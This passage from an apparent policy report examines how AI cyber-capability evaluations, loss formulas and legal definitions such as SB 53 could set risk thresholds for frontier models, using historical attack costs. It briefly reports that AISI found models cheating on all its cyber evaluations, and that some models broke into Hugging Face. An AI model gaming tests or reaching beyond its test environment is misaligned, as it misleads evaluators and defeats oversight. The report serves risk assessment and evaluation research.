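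Tests also stop showing the limit of a model's ability once the model can complete their hardest tasks. AISI measures models partly by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. AISI could tell that the model was very capable, but not how long a task it could complete. A company whose threshold was the ability to complete tasks that take an expert a month could not have used this test to decide whether the model had crossed it.

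Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. Models process text in units called tokens, and AISI capped the time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

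The size of the token cap could decide whether a model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Every run succeeded without the 50-million-token cap that AISI used for its harder capture-the-flag tasks in April, but at most half would have finished under it. Attackers have no reason to keep to an evaluator's cap, so a threshold needs to specify a budget that reflects what they might spend. Better software for directing the model can also raise scores.

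Small samples add more uncertainty. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore differ less on The Last Ones than their scores suggest. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI's May post gives three. Differences like these should not decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because both Astra models solved the range every time they finished a run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

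Models can also get a good score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer somewhere in the test system has not shown that it could carry out the intended attack. It may have shown a different dangerous ability, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. Evaluators have to read records of what the model did to tell the difference.

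Evaluators also have no agreed success rate at which a model counts as able to complete an attack. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a defended network, though, the first failure might alert the security team and make further attempts useless. The right threshold therefore depends on whether attackers can retry, which a test without defenders can't establish.

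### Which stages of an attack get cheaper?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more direct way to connect test results to attackers. They ask which demanding stages of an attack would take less time, expertise or money with a model's help. They argue that these requirements have kept many people from carrying out sophisticated attacks, so a model that removes one of them matters more than one that speeds up an easy step.

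The method has four stages:

1. Evaluators choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven representative types of attack.
2. They look for the bottlenecks in each attack, using records of past incidents and experts' estimates of what each stage costs.
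3. They design tests of whether a model can reduce those costs. The tests can measure how long a task takes, how often the model succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets.
4. They run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the cost of the attacks.

Bottlenecks matter because making one stage of an attack cheaper leaves the cost of the other stages unchanged. An attack might cost $100,000, with $60,000 spent on finding a flaw, $30,000 on building the tools and $10,000 on everything else. A model that cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 90% reduces the total to $46,000, while one that cuts the cost of "everything else" by 90% reduces it only to $91,000. Yet the two models might get the same score if each were tested only on the stage it helps with. Even if finding the flaw became free, the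 attack would still cost $40,000. To cut the total to a tenth, as in Magic's threshold for experts, a model would have to help with nearly every stage.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the approach on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 private challenges, including four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is about models from early 2025, and the original research that AISI saw in the Astra models suggests that it may no longer hold.

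This method comes closest to measuring uplift among those that test only the model, because it starts from what the attack already costs. It also helps evaluators decide which abilities to test, which Google DeepMind's own threshold does not specify. But the estimates are uncertain, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of each stage are subjective and depend on context.

The method also fits experts better than novices. If an expert would need three months to find a flaw, evaluators can compare the cost of that work with the cost of using the model. A novice might never find the flaw alone, so evaluators would have no original cost to compare. A trial would be more informative for novices, because it could show whether the model lets them do something they couldn't do before.

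Attacks don't necessarily become more frequent when they become cheaper. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators often treat success on a test as direct evidence of risk. A full assessment would identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate its consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard but only partly estimates its frequency, and it doesn't estimate the consequences. Frequency also depends on whether attackers think a tool saves money, works at scale, is easy to use and avoids detection.

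Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Models could write convincing emails by late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing attacks in 2023. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sharp fall after a free web domain service closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite research suggesting that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how persuasively a model writes would measure a skill those scammers don't want.

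The evidence about adoption is now dated. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed for this by noting that attackers might be slow to adopt new tools. Their logical point still stands, but it is a stronger objection to using test scores as evidence of large-scale harm than to using them as evidence of capability, because a company can establish that a model lets novices break into a network even if it doesn't know how many novices will try.

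Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that evaluators include economic measures. AISI's figure of $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy is a start. To judge whether criminals would use the model, evaluators would also need to know what the same access costs by other means, such as buying a stolen password.

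## Can the size of future harm be estimated before release?

Researchers can roughly estimate how much a model would add to losses from common attacks such as ransomware, but even these estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on who makes them. The evidence is weakest for rare attacks that could cost more than $1 billion, which are the attacks that thresholds based on size of harm are meant to cover.

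### The loss formula

To estimate yearly losses from cyberattacks, researchers can multiply four numbers for each attacker tier and add up the results:

*Expected yearly loss = the sum, over attacker tiers, of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success*

The expected loss is an average over many possible years, so a rare attack adds to it even though it causes no loss in most years.

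A test before release is most informative about the chance of success. It gives only partial information about the other terms:

| Term | What a test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How much skill and money someone needs to attack with the model | How many people want to, and whether they have the contacts to profit from it |
| Attempts per attacker | The time and cost of each attempt | How many attacks criminals think they can risk before the police notice |
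| Chance of success | How often the model succeeds on a test network | How well real defenders would respond |
| Loss per success | How far the model gets through a network | Which target attackers choose, and how quickly it recovers |

Tests can at least show whether cost would limit the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. Split among 2,000 criminals, that is $840 each for five attempts, so cost alone wouldn't stop them.

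The formula multiplies its four terms, so their errors multiply too. If all four estimates are three times too high, the total is 81 times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the total is still less certain than any single term. If the errors are independent and each term could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be off by a factor of about nine.

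### Two models with the same expected loss

In this invented example, Model A helps novices and Model B helps expert teams:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2,000 novices | 10 expert teams |
| Attempts each per year | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of success, without and with the model | 1% and 3% | 1% and 2% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly loss, without and with the model | $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion | $1 billion and $2 billion |
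| Yearly chance of at least one $10 billion attack, without and with the model | None | 9.6% and 18.3% |

Models A and B each add $1 billion to the expected yearly loss. A company that tests for novice uplift would flag Model A because novices succeed three times as often with it, even though no single attack causes close to $1 billion in damage. The same company would find no novice uplift from Model B, which nearly doubles the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack.

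Losses would also vary much more from year to year with Model B. With Model A, about 300 attacks succeed each year, and the total loss is almost always between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion. With Model B, about four years in five pass without a successful attack, and each of the others costs at least $10 billion. Analysts could check a forecast for Model A within a year or two, but they might have to wait decades to check one for Model B. Even ten years without a successful attack would be weak evidence that Model B was safe, because that would have a 13% chance of happening with the model and a 37% chance without it.

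Evaluators would have a similar problem before release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 770 attempts with the model and 770 without it. A large company could probably arrange that with novices. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2% would take about 2,300 attempts in each group, all by expert teams against something as well protected as a power grid. In practice, evaluators would have to test parts of the attack and infer the rest.

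### The two models under the legal definitions

The 300 successful attacks with Model A would cost three times SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. They would count toward it only if the targets were critical infrastructure, such as small clinics and water utilities, and if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. A court would also have to accept that attacks by 2,000 people who don't know each other form a "series of cyberattacks" under the bill. The court might require a common plan or decide that using the same model was enough of a link.

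One successful attack with Model B would do 20 times the damage SB 1047 required, and a power grid is clearly critical infrastructure. But finding a single zero-day might not count as providing precise instructions, which the bill also required.

SB 53 appears to cover neither model. More than 200 of the attacks with Model A would have to count as a single incident to exceed the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage. An attack with Model B would exceed it if more than a tenth of the $10 billion in harm was property damage. But the expert teams direct their attacks, so these would not seem to meet the law's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight. The same attack could qualify if a team gave Model B a target and left it to work alone.

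The FRONTIER Act also requires a single incident, so it would exclude Model A. It is more likely to cover Model B, because its clause on help with a "cyber weapon" has no condition on human oversight. Malware that destroys grid equipment would probably be a cyber weapon, and the help would probably not be publicly available.

SB 53's unclear wording on material contribution also leaves open which probability to use. A developer could count only the 8.7 percentage points that Model B adds to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, while a regulator could count the full 18.3% if every team uses the model.

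### How researchers have filled in the formula

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-part formula to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best team. Adam Swanda, who co-wrote the 2025 critique of treating test scores as direct evidence of risk, also worked on the project.

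Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized businesses. The groups break in through a software flaw, steal data, encrypt the company's systems and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly losses if AI gave these groups no useful help:

| Term | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
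|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Estimated step by step |
| Ransom per success, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

With the two costs rounded to $0.8 million, the calculation is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

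The 6.4% is the chance that every step of the attack succeeds. It comes from multiplying the groups' chances of success at nine uncertain steps, including a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running their malicious code and a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges. If a model made it certain that the malicious code would run, the overall chance would double to 12.8%. Making data theft certain would raise it only to 7.5%, because that step already has an 85% chance of success.

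The other terms have much weaker support. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. The yearly loss would be about $410 million if there were 40 such groups and about $10 million if there were one.

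Three methods gave different estimates of the number of attempts: 150 based on how much work a group could handle, 350 based on records of past successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. Murray and colleagues chose 200, giving more weight to the workload estimate.

They also checked the result against reported ransom payments. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups, or about $600 million if everyone in the business earns at a similar rate. That is fairly close to a reported global total of $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the overall scale is plausible, but it can't confirm the individual terms, because an overestimate of the number of groups, for example, could cancel out an underestimate of how often they attack.

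### What the experts disagreed about

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence for each. The levels were defined by tasks from two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For example, an expert might estimate how many groups would attack if they had a model that could find a particular flaw in real software.

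The experts disagreed most about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. They disagreed less about the chances of success. Part of this difference may be mathematical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. But the experts' reasons suggest that they also disagreed about what limits ransomware gangs. Some argued that technical skill was not the main barrier to joining one. LockBit, for example, had required new affiliates to deposit a bitcoin. Others doubted that groups would want to attack more often if this attracted the police, or that they could demand more money from businesses that couldn't afford to pay it.

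These are mostly questions about criminals and their victims, so a better test of the model would do little to answer them, although it could narrow the range for the chance of success.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which made estimates in the role of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large.

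The simulated experts put the most likely number of ransomware groups at 10 in the baseline, about 12 with the best models of late 2025, and about 18 with a model that could complete all the benchmark tasks. If nothing else changed, 18 groups would cause about $184 million of damage a year, $82 million more than the baseline.

AI at the time increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two, espionage by a top state team and ransomware attacks on large companies. Unreliable tools could reduce losses by misleading skilled attackers. But the reductions were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the baseline's most expensive outcomes.

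The scenario most like Model B has some of the weakest evidence. In it, a state team uses a zero-day to enter a large American electricity company's network and cuts power to about a million customers, causing billions of dollars in losses. This attack could exceed SB 53's financial threshold, depending on how much of the loss was property damage. However, only simulated experts estimated how AI would affect it. The one scenario human experts assessed involves losses of less than $1 million per attack.

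Murray and colleagues left out several things that matter for a harm-magnitude threshold. They converted all harm into dollars, so their results can't show whether an attack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They didn't include improvements in defence, and they assumed that attackers had full access to the model, although they suggest adding a term for the chance of getting past its safeguards. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using Model A, its extra loss would fall from $1 billion to about $100 million.

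The method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If no novice has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Researchers would have to estimate directly how many attackers there would be with the uplift, without data from past attacks.

Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for these laws. Murray and colleagues note that a few extreme attacks can account for much of the expected loss, and that experts find such attacks hard to estimate. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. Applying SB 53 requires knowing that chance for a single incident, because expected loss doesn't distinguish Models A and B, which have the same effect on it.

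Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions and describe them as a starting point for criticism. The results are more useful for comparisons, such as judging which stages of an attack defenders should watch. No single term in the formula drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios, which suggests that a test of success rates alone would miss some of the increase.

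### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence. A Bayesian network represents uncertain facts as points and connects those that affect each other. When researchers learn more about one fact, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues apply the approach to phishing, breaking the risk into measurable variables and combining them into an overall estimate.

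A small network with invented numbers illustrates one step of the calculation. Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a new model can reliably write personalized phishing emails. A phishing campaign has a 6% chance of success if the model can do this and a 2% chance if it can't. Before any testing, the estimated chance of success is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2%, or 3.2%.

The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones would pass. The chance that it is capable rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. The estimated chance of a successful campaign rises to about 4.6%. It stays below 6% because an incapable model might also have passed. Under a simple capability threshold, the model would be classed as capable once it passed, whereas the network's estimate also depends on how reliable the test is.

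The same method can use evidence from real attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, according to Anthropic, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. At that rate, one person would reach about 200 organizations a year, the number of attempts Murray and colleagues assumed for a group of ten. The case provides evidence about the number of attempts, which a test before release can't do, but one case that investigators happened to discover can't establish how often most criminals attack.

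Jackson and colleagues think that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one, but they don't propose any of their own. A network still requires judgement, because someone has to supply its probabilities. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no factors, a full network needs 32 probabilities for that outcome alone.

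Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, but kept the number of estimates manageable by making each step depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score. These simplified networks can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they are unreliable for other questions, such as how much success at one stage should change the estimate for another.

### Should a risk estimate decide the case?

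Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They give an example of a risk threshold for cyberattacks: a model must not increase the likelihood that criminals use it to cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Their method has four steps:

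1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the main ways in which a model could lead to the harm.
3. Find the capabilities at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards.
4. Test models for those capabilities.

Suppose a regulator barred any model that added more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. Model B, which adds 8.7 points, would be well over the limit. With ten attempts a year, a model would reach the limit by raising each team's chance of success from 1% to 1.11%. Evaluators would need about 135,000 attempts in each group to detect so small a change, so they would have to look for a capability that is easier to detect, such as finding zero-days in power grid control software. The limit would still help them decide how cautious to be.

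Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits directly concern the harm society wants to avoid and let companies compare different dangers on the same scale. Without them, a company might spend heavily on preventing a small risk of cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

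The main argument against relying on these limits is that the estimates are unreliable. One reason is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps so that no assessor controls the final figure.

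For these reasons, they think that a risk estimate should be one consideration among several, at least until estimates improve. A high estimate could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking release. This is a reasonable compromise for Model B. If the estimate is 8.7 points, the true figure might be 1 point or 30, but even 1 point would justify a closer look.

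Anyone setting a limit also has to choose what it covers. If a company checks 20 kinds of attack separately and allows an increase of one percentage point for each, it could accept a total increase of nearly 20 points. The American space industry once had separate limits for three dangers from a rocket launch, each about 30 in a million. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same.

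Choosing a baseline is also difficult. When a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in risk, but they say it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Other industries don't share a standard level of acceptable risk that could be applied to AI either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

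Work published since 2024 has mostly made the method more practical, but caution is still needed. Murray and colleagues provide the kind of risk model the second step requires. They argue that expected harm is a more concrete basis for agreement than capabilities, though they don't think their own numbers are ready for that use. Jackson and colleagues add a way to revise estimates as evidence arrives. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reached a view similar to that of Koessler and colleagues.

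Regulators have changed more since Koessler and colleagues wrote that they had not yet used capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice now relies on these thresholds and also allows risk estimates, which is close to the combination Koessler and colleagues recommended.

### Does "foreseeable and material risk" need a number?

SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify a probability. Courts have had little time to interpret the phrase since the law took effect in January 2026. Negligence cases are probably the best guide to "foreseeable", and securities cases offer some help with "material".

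Courts don't usually require a numerical estimate to find that harm was foreseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1983), a car hit a man in a phone booth beside a busy road, and the California Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable. The court explained that an event is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account, even if it is not more likely than not. The person must be able to foresee the general character of the harm but doesn't need to foresee exactly how it will happen.

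By that standard, the risk from Model B would almost certainly be foreseeable. A developer that knew its model helped expert teams attack power grids could foresee a major blackout without knowing which grid they would choose or which flaw they would use. A risk with a much smaller probability might also be foreseeable.

California courts can require harm to be more foreseeable when it comes from someone else's crime, as it usually does in a cyberattack. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a shopping centre would have to hire security guards only if violent crime there was highly foreseeable. The court thought it rarely would be without similar past crimes there. A developer could likewise argue that a billion-dollar attack isn't highly foreseeable because nobody has used its models in one. A regulator could answer that the court required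 high foreseeability because hiring guards is a heavy burden, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to plan and report. Waiting for a similar attack would also defeat the purpose of a law about catastrophes.

In deciding what is "material", the US Supreme Court has considered both probability and size. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), it held that whether merger talks were material to investors depended on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), it held that reports of a drug's side effects could be material even if they were not statistically significant. These cases concern what investors would want to know, so they are only an analogy, but they suggest that a small chance of a very large loss can be material, and that a court might not accept "no statistically significant uplift" as a complete answer.

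One well-known negligence test resembles the loss formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the injury. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that attempts to put numbers on these factors were illusory and, if useful at all, helped draw attention to the factor that mattered most. Murray and colleagues recommend using their own results in a similar way.

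A developer can apply SB 53's term "material" without a numerical threshold when the risk is clearly large or clearly negligible. In harder cases, two developers might both estimate a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $5 billion attack, and one might call it material while the other didn't. A threshold in the law would settle that disagreement but create another about whether the estimate was right. If estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, they can distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.01% chance but not a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

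Timing also makes the standard harder to apply. A developer under SB 53 has to judge the risk before any attack has happened, whereas a jury in a negligence case usually considers foreseeability after an accident, when it knows what went wrong. The developer could record the range of probabilities it considered, the evidence for each term and the point at which it would have called the risk material. A court or regulator could then examine that reasoning without deciding whether the true probability was 1% or 3%.

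## Which framing fits the damage cyberattacks have done?

Published estimates put the cost of at least six cyberattacks since 2017 at more than $1 billion each, which is SB 53's financial threshold. But much of that cost came from interrupted business, which the law may not count, and researchers have not tied 50 deaths to any single attack. Damage is also less closely tied to the attacker's skill than many company thresholds might suggest.

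### What the largest attacks cost

The NotPetya malware crippled computers in Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread around the world. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the US government blamed the Russian military. The public statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018), mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage". A White House estimate, made public later, put the total at about $10 billion.

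Companies reported far smaller losses from NotPetya than the $10 billion estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a late-2017 count of $1.2 billion in reported losses, and six of the largest corporate victims eventually put their combined losses at about $2.3 billion. The $10 billion estimate therefore depends heavily on victims that never published a figure.

The evidence for the damage done by WannaCry, ransomware that spread in May 2017, is weaker still. The usual loss estimate of about $4 billion comes from Cyence, a company that modelled cyber losses for insurers. Britain's health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, but similar official estimates for other victims are hard to find. The US government attributed the attack to North Korea.

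Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, shut its pipeline for several days in 2021 after a ransomware attack. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The shutdown must have cost far more, but there doesn't seem to be an official estimate.

The cost of the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, is better documented because the company's owner, UnitedHealth Group, reports to investors. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the total for that year at $3.09 billion, using UnitedHealth's own figure. Reed's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs* reports that a ransomware gang claimed responsibility.

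In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that it cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, which Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025) converts to $2.55 billion. Wells (2025) gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organizations and links it to a loose collective of hackers.

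Cryptocurrency thefts are the easiest losses to measure, because anyone can trace the stolen coins on a public ledger. The FBI (2025) blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports a theft four times as large from Binance in October 2026 that the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

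| Attack | Estimated loss | Who estimated it | Class of attacker | Above $500 million and $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $4 billion | Cyence | State-linked | Above both |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | White House | State military | Above both |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No official total; $4.4 million ransom | The company (ransom only) | Criminal group | Unknown |
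| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | UnitedHealth Group | Criminal group | Above both |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | FBI | State-linked | Above both |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.55 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Loose criminal collective | Above both |
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Binance | State-linked | Above both |

The last column compares the thresholds with total losses of any kind, so it does not show whether an attack would meet a legal definition. SB 1047's $500 million threshold, for example, applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure. The attack on Change Healthcare would probably have qualified, but the attacks on a British carmaker and a cryptocurrency exchange probably would not have.

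The estimates also count different things. UnitedHealth's total covers only its own costs, not those of hospitals and pharmacies that couldn't get paid. It also excludes about $9 billion that the company lent to health care providers, since borrowers normally repay most of a loan. The JLR figure includes losses at suppliers and dealers. A similar estimate for the Change Healthcare attack might have been well above $3.09 billion.

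None of the attacks with an estimate falls between $500 million and $1 billion, so the choice between those figures makes no difference here. This is partly because the table contains only famous attacks, and ordinary ones are much smaller. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 organizations that had suffered breaches. At the average cost of $4.99 million, about 200 breaches would add up to $1 billion.

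A threshold of $1 billion for a single incident covers a real class of disaster, but smaller attacks probably do most of the damage in total. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The six losses in the table add up to about $27 billion worldwide over almost ten years. The comparison is rough, because the Council's estimate also includes the theft of trade secrets and other information, but the gap is large.

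### Is interrupted business a loss of property?

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", tangible or intangible. BusinessCloud reports that most of the JLR loss came from lost manufacturing output. The factories and unfinished cars were still there, but the company couldn't build or sell cars as usual.

A court could read SB 53's words in at least three ways. It could count only the cost of repairing or replacing damaged property, including data. It could add the losses that follow from that damage, such as sales a company loses while it rebuilds wiped computers. Or it could treat being unable to use intact property as a loss of property.

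The damage total for the JLR attack depends heavily on that choice. According to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), the company responded by "proactively shutting down our systems". If the court counted only repairs, the total might be a small fraction of $2.55 billion. If it also counted losses that follow from damage, it would have to decide how much of the stoppage came from systems the attackers had damaged and how much from systems JLR had switched off to protect them. The attack would clearly pass $1 billion only if loss of use counted.

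The Change Healthcare figures raise the same problem. UnitedHealth classed $867 million of its 2024 total as business disruption and $2.2 billion as direct response costs. The disruption figure covered lost revenue and the cost of keeping Change's operations going, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Cyberattack could cost UnitedHealth Group up to $1.6B this year*. The response costs included restoring the system, but also suspending some rules on authorizing care to give providers financial relief. If the disruption figure is excluded, about 45% of the response costs would have to count as property damage for the attack to reach $1 billion.

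Merck, a drug company, had a long dispute with its insurers over similar losses. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, NotPetya infected more than 40,000 of Merck's computers and stopped production, and the company had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. If each computer cost $2,000 to replace, all 40,000 would cost $80 million, so most of the claim must have been for something other than hardware.

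In *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Co.* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that an exclusion for hostile or warlike action did not apply to NotPetya. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule. Because the ruling was about the exclusion, it doesn't determine how much of the $1.4 billion was property damage, and it has no direct bearing on SB 53.

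The insurance policies are more useful than the ruling for interpreting SB 53's financial threshold. They covered physical loss or damage to property and expressly included the destruction or corruption of data and software. Property insurance also commonly has separate provisions for income a business loses after such damage, because it isn't obvious that "property damage" includes lost income. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, which supports a narrow reading of its threshold.

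California courts have read similar words in insurance policies fairly narrowly. In *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant Insurance Co.* (2024), a concert promoter filed a claim for venues that had closed during the pandemic. The California Supreme Court held that "direct physical loss or damage" to property normally requires a physical alteration, so losing the use of a venue was generally not enough. A regulator could argue that the case does not apply to SB 53, which omits the words "direct physical" and covers intangible property. Corrupting data also alters something, unlike ordering a building to close.

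The Binance theft fits the financial threshold much better than the attacks on JLR and Change Healthcare, since stolen coins are plainly lost property. Help Net Security reports that Binance's partners froze close to $3 billion within a day. Even if a court subtracted all of that, about $3.3 billion would remain. Binance has since replaced most of the stolen assets with its own money, so the company now bears that part of the loss instead of its customers.

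Physical damage is also easy to classify, though the amounts may be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* describes attackers who changed the temperatures of supermarket fridges in Europe and ruined the food inside. French authorities counted 700 affected sites. The damage in France would reach $1 billion only if each site lost an average of about $1.4 million of food, which is very unlikely.

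The financial threshold therefore works best for large thefts and worst for attacks that stop essential services. This is odd because the law's supporters worried about power grids, and a week-long blackout might destroy little property besides food.

### Deaths that nobody can point to

Cyberattacks seldom kill people directly. They are more likely to cause deaths by delaying care, for instance when doctors can't see test results or ambulances have to go to a more distant hospital. Many of the patients are already very ill, so it is hard to show that a particular patient would have lived without the attack.

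Researchers can still estimate how many extra people die. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared attacked hospitals with other hospitals over the same period. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack.

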